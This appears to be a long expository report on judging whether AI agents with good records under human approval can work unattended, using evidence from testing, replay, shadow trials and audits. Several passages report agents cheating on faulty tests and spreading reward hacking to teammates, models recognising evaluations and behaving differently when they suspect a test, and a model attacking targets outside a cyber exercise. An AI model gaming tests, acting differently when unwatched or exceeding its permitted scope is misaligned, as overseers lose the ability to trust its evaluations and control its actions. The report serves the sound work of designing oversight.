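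Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, the full study behind these figures, concludes that demonstrating reliability for deaths and injuries could take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. A larger fleet would finish sooner, and 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in under two months, but the public would be exposed to all of them before anyone knew how safe they were. An organisation that runs thousands of copies of an agent can also collect cases quickly, but it needs far more reviewers if a person must approve each case.

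### What prior evidence can add

The same observer could accept less testing if they already had good evidence about the system. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this in principle but doubted that such evidence was usually strong enough. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what this earlier evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that a system meets its design goal. The method then gives the most pessimistic conclusion that follows from any set of starting beliefs consistent with that statement.

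*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to recalculate RAND's result. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. To become 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human, the assessor needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million.

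Their formula also applies to the refund agent. Suppose the shop wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%, and the developers were aiming for 0.02%. If the shop is already 90% confident that the developers met their target, it needs 38 clean cases. With 50% confidence it needs 148, almost exactly what the zero-failure bound requires, and with 10% it needs 258.

The shop needs only 38 cases largely because it starts at 90% and has to reach only 95%. The method is therefore only as good as the reasons for the 90%, and a vendor's assurances or a good demonstration would not justify that figure. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety systems that engineers can verify separately from the machine learning. The shop's equivalent might be a payment service that blocks any refund larger than the original payment. Engineers can check that rule thoroughly, and it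 holds whatever the language model outputs. It would not stop a correct amount from going to the wrong customer, so the shop would still need evidence about that mistake.

The conservative method can also require much more testing than the ordinary one, especially after failures. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a fleet has had 43 fatal accidents and its operator wants to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers. RAND's approach requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative method requires about 79 billion, even with 90% confidence at the start.

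The log must also record the type of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. If the log doesn't show which of these happened, an assessor can become dangerously overconfident even while trying to use the data cautiously. Similarly, an approval log that gives no reasons for rejections doesn't distinguish a refund that was $2 too high from one sent to a stranger.

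Salako and Muhammad also describe earlier work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator starts with limited use and expands it as the system builds up a record of safe operation. At each stage, the operator needs confidence only about a limited period ahead, so a short record is much more useful than it would be for a single decision to grant permanent autonomy. After 1,000 clean refunds, an observer who began by treating every error rate as equally likely should expect about a 95% chance that the next 50 will all be right, but only about a 1% chance that the next 100,000 will be.

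## Whether behaviour under approval carries over to unattended work

The calculations for a clean record assume that the agent's future cases will be like its past ones. Removing the reviewer can make that assumption false, even if the record is long and the reviewer never missed a mistake. Without a reviewer, the agent continues from its own uncorrected errors, often on different work, and it may behave differently when nobody seems to be checking.

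### Corrections change what happens next

Suppose the shop's agent handles a whole return by finding the order, registering the returned lamp, refunding the card, updating the stock and emailing the customer. It picks the wrong order, and the reviewer corrects the order number at the first step. The next four steps go well, so the log shows one correction in five proposals. Without the reviewer, the agent would probably have used the wrong order in all five steps.

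*READY or Not* distinguishes review at the end of a task from review during it. In its main example, an agent reads a patient's record and gives a verdict with a confidence level. A rule then determines whether a clinician should review the verdict. Because the rule is applied only after the agent has given its verdict, it can't affect the agent's work. Analysts can save the runs once and replay them under many rules, such as sending a clinician every verdict below 80% confidence, or every verdict below 95%.

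Replaying saved runs doesn't work if people intervene during the task, because each intervention changes what the agent sees and does next. The organisation has to run the agent under the new arrangement or simulate it instead. Approving a single 40-dollar refund is close to reviewing at the end, because the task is over once the reviewer has decided. In a coding session with 60 approvals, people review the work during the task, so nobody can tell from the log how the session would have gone without them.

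Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed a similar problem in 2010 for imitation learning, in which a program learns a task such as driving by copying an expert. Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, measured in situations that arise when the expert drives. When the program drives alone, its first mistake can put it in a situation the expert never got into, and it may then go wrong at every remaining step. The chance that it has gone wrong by step *t* is about ε*t* when ε*t* is small. Adding this up over *T* steps gives about ε*T*²/2 wrong steps, compared with ε*T* if someone returns the program to a situation the expert would be in after each mistake.

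An approval record has the same limitation, because it measures the agent only in situations that a reviewer has kept on course. The table assumes that each step has a 1% chance of a new error, independent of the other steps.

| Steps in the task | Tasks finished without any error | Average wrong steps if a reviewer repairs each error at once | Average wrong steps if the first error spoils every later step |
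|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.2 | 2 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5 | 11 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 |

With a perfect reviewer, the approval record would show a 1% error rate for all four lengths. The last column is the worst case, because an agent that repairs some of its own errors will do better.

Agents do not reliably repair their errors, though. Wang and colleagues, who described the agent that renamed its own chat account, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs. The original error typically came about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the error. Because all 95 runs had failed, the sample can't show how often agents recover and succeed.

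### Coding agents on chains of requests

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured how uncorrected mistakes affect later work. It used the histories of 140 open-source Python projects to build 280 chains of 20 programming requests. An agent received each request in a fresh conversation and worked on the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests checked the result of each request, but the agent never learned the outcome and received the next request even if the tests had failed.

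The ten agents completed an average of 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of chains of 20 requests ended with code that passed every test. Much of that drop is expected, because each chain has 20 chances for a failure. If each request had an independent 95% chance of success, only 36% of chains would have no failures. The agents completed 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking earlier work, and in some others they fixed the problems before the end.

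The better evidence that mistakes spread is that the next request's failure rate rose by an average of 18 percentage points after a single undetected mistake. Part of the rise was because the requests that followed mistakes were harder. But agents still failed 9 to 19 points less often on the same requests when they started from the developers' own correct code. Across the chains, agents completed 66% to 84% of individual requests, depending on the model.

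Agents built on their own code almost as well as on human code when the hidden tests had confirmed it was correct, with an average difference of about one percentage point. They did much worse when their code contained mistakes that nobody had caught. A team that checks and repairs each change before requesting the next would record something close to the 95%, but would be wrong to expect the same from a long unattended run.

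Cuadron and Gupta also tried a minimal form of supervision. After each failed request, the agent received a message saying only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair its work. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. Once the agent had repaired a mistake, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. Restarting the agent without the message did not help, so the improvement came from the message rather than the second attempt. However, the repairs also increased the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

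The supervisor in this experiment was a set of hidden tests that flagged every failure they were designed to find. A human reviewer who misses as many silent defects as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment would trigger far fewer repairs, but a reviewer who explains what is wrong gives the agent more information. The projects were all written in the same language and many were small, so the percentages may not apply to a large commercial codebase.

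When an organisation removes the reviewer, other parts of the system have to catch the mistakes. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked for those parts in 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly described how software handles the agent's tool calls. Only 6 were clear about where the agent has to stop for a check, 4 about whether the checker was independent of the agent, and 2 about how to recover from a mistake. The sample was not random, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Still, a team that copies a published design may leave out much of what the reviewer used to do.

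### When the work changes

An organisation usually gives an agent more autonomy so that it can do more work, and the extra work is rarely identical to the old. Suppose a shop's agent handles refund requests under approval. Simple requests are 90% of its cases and disputes are 10%, with error rates of 0.5% and 6%, so its overall error rate is 1.05%. The shop then lets the agent work unattended and also sends it disputes that employees used to handle, which raises disputes to 40% of its cases. The overall error rate rises to 2.7%, although the agent is no worse at either type.

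The shop could have predicted the 2.7% if its log recorded the type of each case, but not the error rate on a type the agent had never handled, such as refunds in a foreign currency. A reviewer who handles 100 refunds a day also limits how many wrong ones the shop can pay in a day, and that limit disappears when the agent works unattended. If customers learn that the shop pays small claims within seconds, some may send false ones, and the approval record contains few such cases.

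#### Agents that learn from other agents

Unattended agents often read one another's work, which can change how they behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the test, which its instructions forbade.

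In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated. When the file contained only honest work, 4% cheated. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases. An approval record from agents working alone would therefore have badly underestimated cheating in a team.

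In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. This is a reason for an organisation whose agents share a memory to keep rejected proposals out of it, or at least to add a warning. When an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, cheating fell sharply, although most agents still cheated if the system had already accepted a cheat.

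Changing how an organisation accepts work may be enough by itself to change how an agent behaves. Vaid found that 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. A team that replaces its human approver with automatic tests, and tells the agent so, is adding a similar sentence.

The effect varied greatly between models and problems. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a faulty test that made honest success impossible. The results show that an agent's behaviour can change drastically around other agents, but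 they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

### When the agent appears to be tested or watched

People often work more carefully when a supervisor is present, and an AI agent may also act differently when someone seems to be checking its work. Most of the evidence about agents comes from tests rather than approval gates.

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. In a random pair of one test and one real transcript, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best. But the models were asked directly, so the result doesn't show that they would consider the question unprompted or act on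 their answer.

Developers check the reasoning that a model writes before it acts for unprompted signs that it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, includes tests by the evaluation group Apollo Research. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest setting. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how it would behave elsewhere. Anthropic made a similar judgement in October 2025, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. It declined to publish full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had so often recognised them as tests.

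Realistic tasks seem to raise suspicion of a test less often. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' work, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of them. The rate in the original sessions, which came from several models, was 0.76%. Staged approval is more realistic than artificial tests because the refunds, customers and money are real, but the agent may still be able to tell that a person has to approve its actions.

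#### Does it change what agents do?

The evidence is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. One model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other models differed in the same direction. But the two sets of episodes may have differed in other ways, and suspicion did not always lead to caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that this was probably a test and that refusing might be the right answer, but then carried out the pour it had been considering.

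Experiments that directly change a model's suspicion that it is being tested are more informative, but their results also conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one experiment where adding or removing thoughts about testing changed how often a model acted covertly, and another where this had at most small effects on models' answers. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the model cooperated modestly more with misuse and harmful instructions, while most other results changed little, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* reports a similar pattern for Anthropic's later Mythos Preview model, with limited effects on deception.

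#### Strategy and ordinary sensitivity to context

An agent could strategically behave well under approval because it reasons that someone is checking, and behave worse when nobody is. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" when a model acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. OpenAI points out that reasoning about oversight is not harmful in itself. It identifies oversight gaming by reading the model's written reasoning, which can't prove what caused the behaviour.

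Most changes in an agent's behaviour can be explained without assuming that it is acting strategically, because language models respond to everything in their instructions and surroundings. In OpenAI's tests in workplace applications, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised payments or data leaks in 18.8% of runs. When its instructions also said when to pause for the user's approval, the rate fell to 8.0%, though some of that drop may come from runs in which the agent stopped to ask. The instructions made little difference for Astra, whose rate was 3.4% without them and 3.0% with them. If an organisation deletes instructions like these when it stops requiring approval, an agent like GPT-5.6 Sol may become less careful.

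In its own tests of Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the wording of instructions had a large effect on the model's behaviour in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often asked for permission before certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. An unattended agent will often have nobody to answer such requests. Astra frequently suspected that the exercise was a simulation, and the institute could not tell how much this affected the results.

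Anthropic's benign explanation for its finding is that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests. Suppressing that consideration would then make the model worse at spotting misuse, without revealing how it behaves when nobody is watching.

How the organisation should respond depends on the cause. If the cause is a change in wording, it can keep the old instructions after promotion, or compare the agent's behaviour with and without them. If the agent behaves well because it expects a check, collecting more approvals would not help, since the agent could pass every trial that it recognises as one. None of these measurements shows an agent that handles refunds correctly only because somebody approves them. That possibility matters most for actions that could do serious harm and that an approval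 record would otherwise seem to justify leaving unattended.

### Replaying a task without the reviewer

A supervised run shows what happened after a correction, but not what would have happened without it. Counterfactual replay is a way to estimate this by rerunning the task from the point of intervention with one thing changed.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where AI agents issued refunds, cancelled orders and adjusted stock. They took runs in which the agent had failed and asked another AI model to choose one action to replace. For each choice, the procedure was:

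1. Restore the simulation to the exact state before that action, by repeating every earlier action and checking that the results match.
2. Carry out the replacement and let the same agent continue alone to the end, five times.
3. Return to the same point, repeat the agent's original action, and again let it continue five times.
4. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

The third step works like a placebo in a drug trial. An agent's choices vary from run to run, so it may succeed on a second attempt even if nobody changes anything. When Canale and Soulis restarted the failed runs at random steps with the original action, the agent succeeded 28% of the time. Without this comparison, they would have credited those successes to an intervention.

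The best of 13 models chose replacements that raised the success rate by 51 percentage points. Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs live. Each could step in once, just before an irreversible action such as a refund, without knowing how the run would end. On runs heading for failure, they raised the success rate by 31 to 46 points. One model raised the success rate by 45 points when it analysed the failed runs afterwards, but by only 31 when it supervised the same runs live. Analysing logs with hindsight can therefore overstate what a live reviewer would have prevented. These supervisors were AI models, and the failed runs were chosen because the agent failed them consistently, so the numbers are not estimates of what a human reviewer adds.

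To judge an approval record, the shop would restore the state before each of the reviewer's corrections, let the agent's original proposal through, and let the agent finish alone. Suppose the reviewer corrected something in 50 of 1,000 returns, and in the replays the agent repaired its own mistake in 20 of them but not in the other 30. Then 3% of returns would have gone wrong without the corrections, plus any in which the reviewer missed a mistake. The replays would also show how far each mistake spread, which the log can't show.

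Developers of self-driving cars do something similar. When a safety driver, who sits ready to take control, takes over from the software, engineers simulate what the car would have done otherwise. In 2020 the self-driving company Waymo published results from about 6 million miles of driving in Arizona, most of it with safety drivers. It counted 47 collisions or other contacts, of which 18 happened on the road and 29 only in simulation, so a count of the real ones alone would have missed more than half.

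How reliable a replay is depends on how realistic the simulation is. Waymo had to model how other road users would react, and the shop would have to model what a customer writes back after receiving the wrong refund. OpenAI used simulated tool responses when it replayed employees' coding tasks, and tested their realism by asking another model to pick the real session from each pair. The model wrongly picked the simulated one 43% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

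OpenAI's replay also kept the earlier conversation fixed and generated only the last turn, so Astra started from a history that a person and an earlier model had shaped. This is a reasonable way to compare two models, and OpenAI found about half as many serious flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it can't show how errors would accumulate if Astra worked alone from the beginning. Testing that requires letting the agent continue from its own mistakes to the end of the task.

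### When the record should carry over

These problems are much smaller for some kinds of work. If the shop's agent handles one refund at a time, starts each in a fresh conversation and keeps no notes, a mistake on one customer's refund can't affect the next. If a rejected refund goes to an employee instead of back to the agent, the reviewer's decision comes at the end of the task and doesn't affect the agent's later work. The approval record then measures nearly the same behaviour the shop will get without a reviewer, apart from the mistakes the reviewer missed.

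The experiments give some evidence that behaviour under approval carries over to unattended work. Cuadron and Gupta's agents did well on single requests when the existing code was correct, whether a person or the agent had written it. Vaid found that cheating carried over to a new problem within one conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated, so a fresh start removed most of the difference.

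After promotion, the shop should also keep the same model, instructions, tools and refund limit, and send the agent the same mix of cases. It can remove the pause for approval without telling the agent that its work is now accepted automatically. If it also raises the limit to 500 dollars, gives the agent a memory and connects it to a second agent that manages stock, the old record provides little evidence about how the new arrangement will work. The shop could first collect evidence about each of those changes by making them while the reviewer is still there.

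## Evidence that does not depend on approval clicks

An approval record does not show which mistakes the reviewer missed or what the agent would do if nobody corrected it. The organisation can fill many of these gaps with known answers, later outcomes and experts' independent judgements.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Gap it fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Live cases that people handle | The agent's error rate on current work | Mistakes that a reviewer would miss |
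| Tests with known answers | Past cases and their correct answers | Accuracy without help, and how much review a target requires | Performance alone, before the agent can do harm |
| Random removal of approval | Cheap, reversible live actions | Results of the agent's own actions | What changes when the reviewer leaves |
| Expert pilot | Finished answers that experts judge | A rule for releasing answers without review | Which work can skip review |
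| Automated tests and AI graders | Logs and final results | A verdict on every case | Cases that people have no time to check |

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent decides on live cases while people do the work, and its decisions have no effect. The shop's employees could handle refunds as usual for a month while the agent reads the same messages and logs its decisions where they can't see them. The shop then has the agent's decision on every case, and no reviewer has filtered or corrected these decisions.

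Employees also make mistakes, so the agent's rate of disagreement with them can overstate its error rate. If the agent and the employees each get 2% of refunds wrong, on different cases, they will disagree on 4%. An expert should settle each disagreement without knowing which decision was the agent's. The expert should also check a random sample of the cases where they agree, because the agent and an employee can make the same mistake.

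An expert's judgment is stronger evidence when the expert judges blind. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI systems that check clinical notes, calls a doctor's answer a "measurement" if the doctor gave it without seeing the AI's verdict, and an "endorsement" if the doctor saw the verdict first. An endorsement means only that the doctor checked and did not object. An approval click is an endorsement by this standard, because the person sees what the agent proposes before approving it.

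#### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals call shadow running a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines it as testing a model prospectively in the intended clinical setting, without affecting patient care or the institution's operations. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) see a major gap in evidence about how AI products perform locally, which silent trials can help fill.

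*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at GOSH, a British children's hospital. From January to June 2024, a model predicted how long each new heart patient would stay. The software hid its predictions for 1,052 admissions from clinicians, and the researchers later compared them with the actual stays. A silent trial suits this model well because it only made predictions, and each patient's actual length of stay is known once they go home.

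Treatment choices are harder to evaluate this way. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a language model's choices with clinicians' in 493 past admissions. The model's choices agreed more closely with prescribing rules the researchers had fixed in advance. But the patients had received the clinicians' antibiotics, so the study could not show how they would have fared on the model's. The researchers warn that their result does not show the model is safer or clinically better.

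Running an agent in shadow mode has the same limit, because its actions are never carried out. If it decides to ask a customer for a photo of the broken lamp and the employee didn't ask for one, there is no photo for it to judge. The shop can score that first decision, but it has to simulate the rest of the case or stop there. *High Time for Pathology AI* describes a similar limit for silent deployment, which can test speed, technical reliability and accuracy on incoming cases but can't directly establish whether the AI reduces anyone's workload.

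A test called a silent or shadow trial is not necessarily thorough. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review, led by the university's researchers, that found huge variation in how hospitals run silent trials and what they measure. A vendor's statement that its agent has passed a shadow trial means little unless the vendor also says how many cases were tested and who decided what was correct.

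### Tests on cases with known answers

An organisation can also run the agent on past cases whose correct answers it already knows. READY, the method that researchers at the company Scale AI set out in *READY or Not*, uses such a test to decide how much human review to keep. It has three phases:

1. The agent works through every case alone. Evaluators score each result against the known answer and save whatever the agent gave as its confidence.
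2. Using half of the cases, the evaluators compare rules for sending low-confidence answers to a person. They choose the cheapest rule that brings the agent and reviewer together up to a target reliability.
3. They freeze that rule and test it on the other half. The rule qualifies only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound reaches the target. If it fails, they can't adjust it and try again on the same cases.

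The last phase is needed because the rule that looks best on one set of cases may have done well there by chance. The researchers chose rules that beat the target by five percentage points in the second phase. Across a range of targets, 95% of those rules then qualified, compared with 46% of rules chosen without the margin.

Let *c* be the share of cases that the agent handles without review, *a* its accuracy on those cases, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end with the right answer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

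*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

The study tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, split into two halves of 375. A typical question was whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The possible verdicts were yes, no and two kinds of "indeterminate".

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own (72.8% and 72.5%). But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a reviewer, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%. The difference came from how well each system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The published figures imply that Sonnet 5 was right on about 84% of the held-out cases it kept, and GPT-5.4 on about 78%. An approval record with only an overall rejection rate would not show this difference.

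A good average is not enough to qualify. GLM-5.2 needed review on only 10.9% of cases and reached an estimated 76.2%, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only by sending every case to a reviewer. It used just five confidence values, which left few possible cutoffs for deciding which cases to send.

#### The assumed reviewer

No clinician reviewed any of these cases, so the results depend on the assumed 90% success rate for human review. The researchers applied this rate to every case a reviewer would see, and their confidence bound doesn't account for uncertainty in it. The cases that reach a reviewer may be harder than average for people as well as for the AI.

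The researchers report how inaccurate reviewers could be before each system failed to qualify. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if 67.7% of reviewed cases ended correctly, while GPT-5.4 would need 80.5%. If reviewers accepted every answer, either system would stay at roughly its own accuracy, which is below the target. The assumption about reviewer accuracy also limits the results, since reviewers who are right 90% of the time can't lift these systems above 90%. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than nine in ten cases to a person.

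So READY gives direct evidence of how an agent performs alone, but its figures for the amount of review still depend on a reviewer who also has to be tested. READY also needs past cases that resemble future ones. A target of 76% would be far too low for refunds, and 375 cases are too few to support a very high target, because even if the shop's agent got all 375 right, the zero-failure bound would rule out only error rates above about 0.8%.

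Evaluators can also run a test with a known answer several times to see whether an agent is consistent. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time. Over three attempts, the agent has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 34% chance of succeeding every time. The 97% figure is useful when a person can pick the best of three drafts, but the 34% figure is more relevant to unattended work, because each customer gets one attempt.

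### Removing approval at random

At some point the organisation has to see what the agent does when its actions count and nobody approves them. A small trial can show this at limited cost if the actions are cheap and reversible. For the shop, it could run like this:

1. The shop picks refunds of up to 40 dollars and sets a limit on the total amount the trial may lose.
2. When a new return arrives, the software draws a random number. One return in ten goes through from beginning to end without approval. The draw covers the whole return because correcting one step changes the steps after it.
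3. The other nine in ten go to the reviewer as usual. The agent has the same instructions in both groups and gets no sign of which group a return is in, apart from the reviewer's decisions.
4. Auditors later check what happened to the money in both groups, without knowing which returns had a reviewer.

Suppose 1,000 returns go through unattended and the auditors find 33 wrong refunds. The agent's unsupervised error rate is about 3.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3% to 4.6%. Among the 9,000 reviewed returns, 30 wrong refunds got through, or 0.33%, so the reviewer was stopping about nine in ten of the agent's mistakes. Seeded errors can estimate the same detection rate, but they may be unrealistic, while this method uses the agent's own mistakes.

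The shop makes at most 33 wrong refunds of 40 dollars each, or 1,320 dollars, some of which it might recover. It also pays for the auditors' time.

The software has to choose at random which returns skip approval. If the reviewer chooses, the easy returns will skip it and the agent will look better than it is. If the shop removes approval only at weekends, the returns with and without approval may come from different kinds of customers.

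A trial like this includes effects that shadow running can't, such as what the customer writes after receiving the wrong refund and how the agent responds. But it is evidence only about the actions in the trial, so a thousand small refunds can't show whether the agent should be allowed to delete customer accounts. A trial on one return in ten may also be too small to change how customers behave.

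Medicine offers a comparison between auditing decisions and measuring their effects. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a language model that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them. Sixty-seven of those recommendations, more than half, appeared in the clinicians' final notes. But risks in the clinicians' original notes disappeared completely in 118 cases.

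Those counts can't show whether patients ended up better or worse off. *From model failure to system harm* reports that a later trial of 9,691 people, randomised in groups, found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days. An organisation that removes approval at random should likewise decide beforehand whether to measure wrong actions or the harm they do.

### Weighting the audits

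Auditors usually can't check every action, and it makes sense to check risky ones more often. The organisation then has to correct for this uneven sampling when it calculates the overall error rate.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 unattended actions, 900 of them routine and 100 risky. Auditors check a random 90 of the routine actions and find 1 error. They check a random 50 of the risky ones and find 3. Each routine action they checked stands for ten, so that 1 error represents about 10. Each risky action stands for two, so the 3 errors represent about 6. The estimate is

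(1 × 10 + 3 × 2) / 1,000 = 16 / 1,000 = 1.6%

Dividing the 4 errors by the 140 audits would give an unweighted error rate of 2.9%, which is too high because risky actions make up more than a third of the audits but only a tenth of the work. If auditors mostly check easy cases because those are quick to check, the unweighted rate will be too low.

The 1.6% is a rough estimate because a single routine error accounts for 10 of the 16 estimated errors. If the auditors had not sampled that action, the estimate would have been 0.6%, and one more routine error would have made it 2.6%. One error in 90 is consistent with a routine error rate as high as about 6%. The separate estimates of 1.1% for routine actions and 6% for risky ones are more useful than the average for deciding which actions to promote.

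The weights are valid only if the auditors choose cases at random within each group and know what share they checked. The shop should investigate every case that a customer complained about, but it can't treat each one as representing ten others, because those cases weren't chosen at random.

*Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on agents that use websites, used an audit of this kind to estimate how often each of its two automated graders was right. One grader was an AI judge and the other was a set of programmed checks. The sample of 120 runs, drawn from 3,759, deliberately included many on which the graders disagreed, because those would reveal the most about their differences. A person judged each sampled run from screenshots and logs without seeing either grader's verdict.

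The two graders disagreed on half of the 120 audited runs, and at least one of them had to be wrong each time, so unweighted results would have made both look much worse than they were. After weighting each group by its share of all runs, the researchers estimated that the AI judge agreed with the person on 92.2% of runs (95% interval 84.5% to 98.1%) and that the programmed checks did so on 88.9% (81.0% to 94.8%). With only 120 audits, the intervals are too wide to show which grader was better.

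### An expert pilot

Experts can also judge the AI's answers in a pilot, before any go out unreviewed. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) uses such a pilot to choose a rule for releasing answers. In its system, one model answers a question, and a second scores the answer from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. The first model can then revise its answer, for up to ten rounds.

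A release rule has a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. For example, the system might release the first answer that scores at least 0.95 within four rounds, and give the question to an expert if none does. Cho and Sun considered three minimum scores and ten round limits, which makes 30 possible rules. The pilot works as follows:

1. The software assigns each pilot question one of the three minimum scores at random, and runs the models until an answer reaches that score or ten rounds have passed.
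2. If an answer reaches the score, an expert judges whether it is right.
3. After a fixed number of expert judgements, the organisation tests whether each rule's error rate is convincingly below its limit, such as 5%.
4. It adopts the rule that releases the most answers among those that pass. If no rule passes, experts keep doing all the work.

The random assignment in the first step spreads the experts' effort across the minimum scores. An answer that scores 0.90 in the second round may differ from the one that finally scores 1.00, so an expert's judgement of the 0.90 answer is no evidence about the final one.

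For a rule with *B* errors among *R* judged answers, the test calculates how likely *B* or fewer errors would be if the true error rate were exactly 5%. Because the pilot tests 30 rules at once, each has to meet a stricter standard than it would alone, which keeps the chance of approving any rule that breaks the limit to at most 10%. For a rule that allows all ten rounds, 88 judged answers without an error are enough, compared with 45 if the organisation were testing only one rule.

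Cho and Sun tried this on questions about financial reports. With 1,000 expert judgements, the pilot led to no approvals in 27 of 30 repetitions, and the system released an average of 2.5% of new answers by itself. With 5,000 judgements, it released 24.17%. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong in both cases, so the extra judgements gave the organisation enough evidence to release more answers but did not make those answers more accurate.

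If judging an answer takes as long as answering the question, experts would recover the time spent on 5,000 judgements only after about 21,000 further questions. Even then, they would handle three quarters of the questions.

Cho and Sun also tested an approach that uses no experts and releases an answer once the second model scores it highly for several rounds in a row. Four versions released 77% to 87% of answers, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong, which exceeded the 5% limit. The two versions that met the limit required perfect scores and released at most 1.3% of answers. A model's repeated approval was therefore a poor substitute for measuring how often its approvals were right.

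On a harder set of questions, one rule had an error rate of only 1.48% in the full calibration data. The pilot's 800 judgements still weren't enough to approve it under a 5% limit, because too few of them concerned answers that the rule would release. Under a 10% limit, 800 judgements were enough in 22 of 30 repetitions.

The study used the benchmark's known answers in place of expert judgments, and Cho and Sun corrected those answers where the official grading was wrong. For a real organisation, the guarantee would assume that its experts judge correctly and that both models stay the same after the pilot. It would cover only answers, not chains of actions that change the systems around them.

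### Automated tests and AI graders

Software can check far more cases than people can. The shop could write a program to verify that each refund matches the order's price and went to the original card. It could also ask a language model to read the whole conversation and grade it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* describes programmed checks as fast and objective but brittle. It recommends AI graders, calibrated against human judgment, for qualities such as politeness.

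Programmed checks can mark good work as failed. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) manually reviewed test scripts that grade agents on computer tasks. It found no runs that the scripts had wrongly passed, but two annotators found 37 and 35 runs that the scripts had wrongly failed. In one, the agent added a spreadsheet column at position D, but the script checked only column C.

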